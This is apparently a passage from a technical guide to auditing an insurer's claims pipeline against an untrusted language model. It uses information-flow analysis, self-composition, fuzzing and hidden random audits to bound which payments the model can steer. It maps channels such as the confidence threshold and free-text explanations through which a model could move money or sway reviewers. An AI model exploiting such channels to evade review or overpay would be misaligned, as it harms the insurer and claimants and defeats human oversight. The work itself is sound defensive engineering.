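2. Replace the model with an adversary that may output anything.
3. Follow the label U from that output through data and branches.
4. List every endorsement.
5. Hold the trusted inputs fixed and find the reachable outcomes.
6. Attach a loss to each outcome.

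Rothstein Morris and colleagues followed much the same order with their two-tank controller, and compared attackers who control different signals. An attacker who rewrites the controller's commands can empty or overflow either tank. Falsifying tank 2's sensor affects only tank 2, but falsifying tank 1's sensor affects both. Similar inputs can give an attacker different amounts of control, so the insurer should examine each of the model's four fields separately and all four together.

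The audit doesn't have to try every value of a field. The insurer's checker tests only whether the confidence is at least 90, just as the tank controller tests only whether a reading is low. The audit can therefore try one value below 90 and one that is 90 or higher, instead of all 101.

### From sinks to endorsements

The obvious sinks are the payment amount and the account that receives it. The insurer should also list the decision to pay without review, the reviewer's decision, the letter to the claimant and the stored claim record, since an error in any of these can hurt someone.

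For step 2, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) draws a similar trust boundary for agents that hold payment keys and other credentials, with the runtime and tools inside it and the model outside. The paper assumes an injection has already succeeded and studies whether the surrounding code would carry out the resulting call, such as a refund to the attacker's account. The insurer's adversary is slightly stronger because it doesn't need a hostile claimant.

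Inside the payment code, only the account number keeps the label T. Outside it, the explanation carries the label U into the letter, the reviewer's screen and the claim record. The test for malformed output also makes the number of queries depend on the model. The pipeline has five endorsements, and none of them has a marker in the code:

| Where the insurer starts to trust the output | What it accepts |
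|---|---|
| Test for malformed output | Whether to query the model again |
| Confidence threshold | Whether a person sees the claim |
| Payment line | The category and the amount |
| Posting and saving the explanation | Whatever the text states |
| Reviewer's approval | The amount on the screen |

### Checking two copies as one program

Ordinary verification tools check one run of a program at a time, but noninterference compares two. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, join a program to a renamed copy of itself, so that one run of the combined program contains two runs of the original. For the insurer, the combined program could look like this:

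```
r1 = decide(trusted, outputs1)
r2 = decide(trusted, outputs2)
assert r1.account == r2.account
```

The checker may query the model up to four times, so each `outputs` variable holds up to four model outputs. A solver searches for trusted inputs and two sets of outputs that make the assertion fail. If a complete search finds none, the insurer has proved that the model can't affect which account receives the money. If the last line compares payments instead, the solver soon finds a counterexample.

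*ct-fuzz* (2019), which describes a tool for finding timing leaks, states the theorem behind this method. If a program never crashes on its own, it is secure exactly when its self-composition never crashes. The self-composition crashes only when two comparable runs have distinguishable results.

Loops make the proof harder because the two copies may run them a different number of times. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) gives an example with two loops, where a secret number determines when the program moves from the first to the second but doesn't affect the result. If a verifier runs one copy after the other, it has to determine what each loop computes. If it advances the copies together whenever both are in a loop, it only has to confirm that their counters and totals stay equal at every step. The insurer's retry loop may need similar treatment if one copy accepts the first output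 and the other accepts the third.

### Replaying old claims

The insurer can replay a stored claim without a solver. It keeps the claim's trusted inputs, substitutes a different model output and runs the checker on a test system that can't reach the bank. If each run takes a ten-thousandth of a second, the insurer can try all 728,008 combinations of category, amount and confidence in about 73 seconds and confirm the original count of 902 outcomes for that claim. Unlike a solver, which can cover every possible claim, replay covers only the claims the insurer selects.

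The insurer should compare the full sequence of events in each run, as well as the payments. In an example from Dongol, an attacker delays a payment until after the user has sent the agent a "cancel" message. The runs with and without the attack contain the same message and the same payment, so only their order reveals the attack. The insurer could face this problem if a claimant withdraws a claim while the checker is still retrying.

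Rerunning the model can help explain why it produced an output. *AgentSentry* (2026) reruns an agent's step without side effects under four conditions, with the user's input either intact or masked, and the content the agent received either intact or sanitised. If the agent still takes an action when the user's input is masked, but not when the content is sanitised, the content is the likely cause. Reruns are useful for investigating an injection, but they can't bound an untrusted model's influence, because the model may later produce an output that didn't appear in any rerun.

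### Fuzzing for interference

When a program is too large for a proof or a complete search, fuzzing is an alternative. A fuzzer runs the program on a stream of partly random inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. Blackwell, Becker and Clark (2025), in *NIFuzz*, describe a fuzzer that looks for leaked secrets in two stages:

1. It keeps the public input fixed, changes the secret and checks whether the public output changes.
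2. When it finds a change, it runs the program with many more secrets and counts the different outputs.

The base-2 logarithm of the largest count for any one public input is a lower bound on the channel capacity. To test integrity, the insurer would treat its trusted inputs as the public input and the model's output as the secret.

Blackwell and colleagues tested NIFuzz on 14 programs with known leaks, the largest of which had about 279,000 lines of code. Eight of the leaks were publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. NIFuzz found all 14 leaks, but at least one of its ten 12-hour runs on Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, found nothing. The table shows the median lower bound for five of the programs.

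| Program | Actual capacity (bits) | Median lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| getsockopt | 8 | 8 |
| RDS | 16 | 15.999 |
| Password checker | 16 | 5.0 |
| NetworkManager | 320 | 18.5 |
| Heartbleed | Over 500,000 | 16 |

These figures are lower bounds because the fuzzer counts only the different outputs it produces. It would need to produce 2³²⁰ different outputs to measure NetworkManager's full 320-bit leak, but its best run produced 738,645, or 19.5 bits. The password checker leaks its full 16 bits only if the input contains more than 65,536 line breaks, which the fuzzer is very unlikely to generate.

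NIFuzz also estimates large leaks by flipping bits of the secret and recording which output bits change. The median estimate for Heartbleed was 443,960 bits, which is much closer to the true figure, but for the password checker it was only 1 bit. This second method can overestimate or underestimate a leak, so its estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds.

A fuzzer can refute noninterference but can't prove it. Fuzzing may still help the insurer check error-handling code, which is easy to leave out of an audit. For example, the checker might paste malformed output into an email to the reviewer, which would give the model another place to write free text. Before testing, the insurer should fix the clock and any random draws so that they can't cause differences between runs.

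### The channel table

The table gives the audit's results for one claim, assuming that code also caps reviewed payments at £900 and that a review costs £20.

| Channel | What the model controls | Bound | Worst loss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | Nothing | 0 bits | £0 | None needed |
| Amount | The payment, up to the cap | 901 payments, if it also picks the category | £900, if the loss never happened | Code reads a signed record |
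| Category | Which cap applies | 8 caps, or 3 bits | £700, the gap between the lowest and highest caps | Audits, or a trusted record of the category |
| Confidence | Whether a reviewer sees the claim | 2 outcomes, or 1 bit | A wrong payment of up to £900 without review | Hidden random audit |
| Malformed output | How many retries the checker makes | 3 retries, then review | £20 and a delay | Deadline |
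| Explanation shown to the reviewer | The argument for a payment | Any payment the reviewer can approve | £900 | Reviewer judges first |
| Explanation shown to anyone else | Almost any text | No useful bound | Unknown | Reason codes |

The losses in different rows overlap, so the insurer shouldn't add them up. The amount, category and confidence all contribute to the same payment, which can't exceed £900.

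### Redesigning the pipeline

The insurer makes four changes:

- Code finds the signed invoice by claim number and reads the amount from it. If there is no invoice, the claim goes to a reviewer.
- A draw hidden from the model selects 2% of automatic payments for audit.
- The model picks one of 16 reason codes instead of writing an explanation.
- Reviewers decide from the scan before they see anything from the model, because people rely less on wrong advice if they judge first. The code pays according to that first decision.

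For claims with a signed invoice, the central code becomes:

```
amount = signed_amount(claim_number)
if category in caps and confidence >= 90:
    pay(min(amount, caps[category]))
else:
    send_to_reviewer()
```

For a claim with a signed invoice for £500, the model still picks the category. If it picks one of the three categories capped at £200, £300 or £400, the insurer pays the cap. If it picks any of the other five, the insurer pays £500. The model can also send the claim to review, so there are five reachable outcomes, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, compared with 902 outcomes and 9.8 bits before.

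The overpayments in this table assume that the correct cap is £200, in which case the worst overpayment is £300. If the correct cap is £500 or more, the model can also underpay by £300. The result depends heavily on invoice size.

| Signed amount | Automatic payments the model can reach | Outcomes, including review | Worst overpayment before | Worst overpayment now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £150 | £150 | 2 | £750 | £0 |
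| £340 | £200, £300, £340 | 4 | £700 | £140 |
| £500 | £200, £300, £400, £500 | 5 | £700 | £300 |
| £900 | £200, £300 and so on up to £900 | 9 | £700 | £700 |

The redesign removes the model's influence over the size of automatic payments on invoices of £200 or less. It doesn't reduce the worst overpayment on a £900 invoice. The insurer could fix this by having a reviewer choose the category on large claims, if it has enough reviewers.

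The smaller count is also easier to prove. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, show that checking a limit of *n* outcomes requires, in general, at least *n* + 1 copies of a program. The limit of five for the £500 claim therefore takes six copies instead of 903, and a limit of nine for every signed amount takes ten. They doubt the method is practical for large limits. They also prove that no fixed number of copies is enough to check a limit on average information flow when inputs are uniformly random, which is another reason to count outcomes.

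The count of five covers only the payment decision. Suppose the letter sent with each automatic payment states the cap and a reason code. The model can then choose among 8 × 16 = 128 letters or send the claim to review. That makes 129 outcomes, or about 7 bits. The extra bits don't change how much the insurer pays, but a false reason could still mislead the claimant.

The audit doesn't change the count either, because the draw is a trusted input that the model can't affect. But the audit does limit how long a pattern of wrong payments is likely to last. At an audit rate of 2%, the first wrong payment selected will be the 50th wrong one on average. If each overpays by £300, the insurer loses an average of £15,000 up to that point. This assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong category and that the insurer stops automatic payments immediately. If audits take a week, the model can make many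 more wrong payments in the meantime.

### What the audit takes on trust

Two-run tests of the code can't find an error that happens whatever the model does. Dongol gives the example of an agent that pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of the invoice, and so passes a test for outside influence. A checker that paid every claim twice would pass the insurer's two-run tests for the same reason, so the insurer also needs ordinary tests.

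The insurer also has to protect the rules. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover policies that let an agent change the policy or the state of the process enforcing it. The insurer would have a similar problem if a program reset the caps each year based on past payments, because the model could gradually raise the caps by inflating those payments.

The pipeline's labels depend on descriptions of how data passes through library functions, and a missing flow can make an untrusted value look trusted. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) has a language model guess these descriptions, then uses a separate analysis to prove that they miss no flows. Guessing can take seconds when computing the description directly takes minutes. This is a sensible use of an untrusted model, because the proof doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its guess.

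Labels are harder to refine when data passes through a language model. Giving the output the labels of all the inputs misses no flows, but it marks some outputs as depending on data the model ignored. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 12–14% of the values programs inserted into prompts didn't affect the output. The paper's tool identifies these values using the model's attention, which determines how information moves between parts of the text. When set to miss about 1% of real flows, the tool removed 44–66% of the false ones.

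The 1% is an average that an adversary could break, like the conformal guarantees for extracted fields. The insurer does not need to take this risk, because it labels all model output U anyway.

**Source records can be false.** If a plumber, or someone else with the plumber's signing key, signs a £900 invoice for a £150 job, the code reads £900 correctly and the audit doesn't detect the overcharge.

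A solver compares only the results named in the assertion, and a fuzzer compares only the outputs it receives, so neither can detect that the insurer left a sink off the list. Suppose the category also affects the claimant's premium the following year. On a claim with a £150 invoice, the audit would correctly report that the model can't cause an overpayment, but the model could still raise the claimant's premium by choosing the wrong category.
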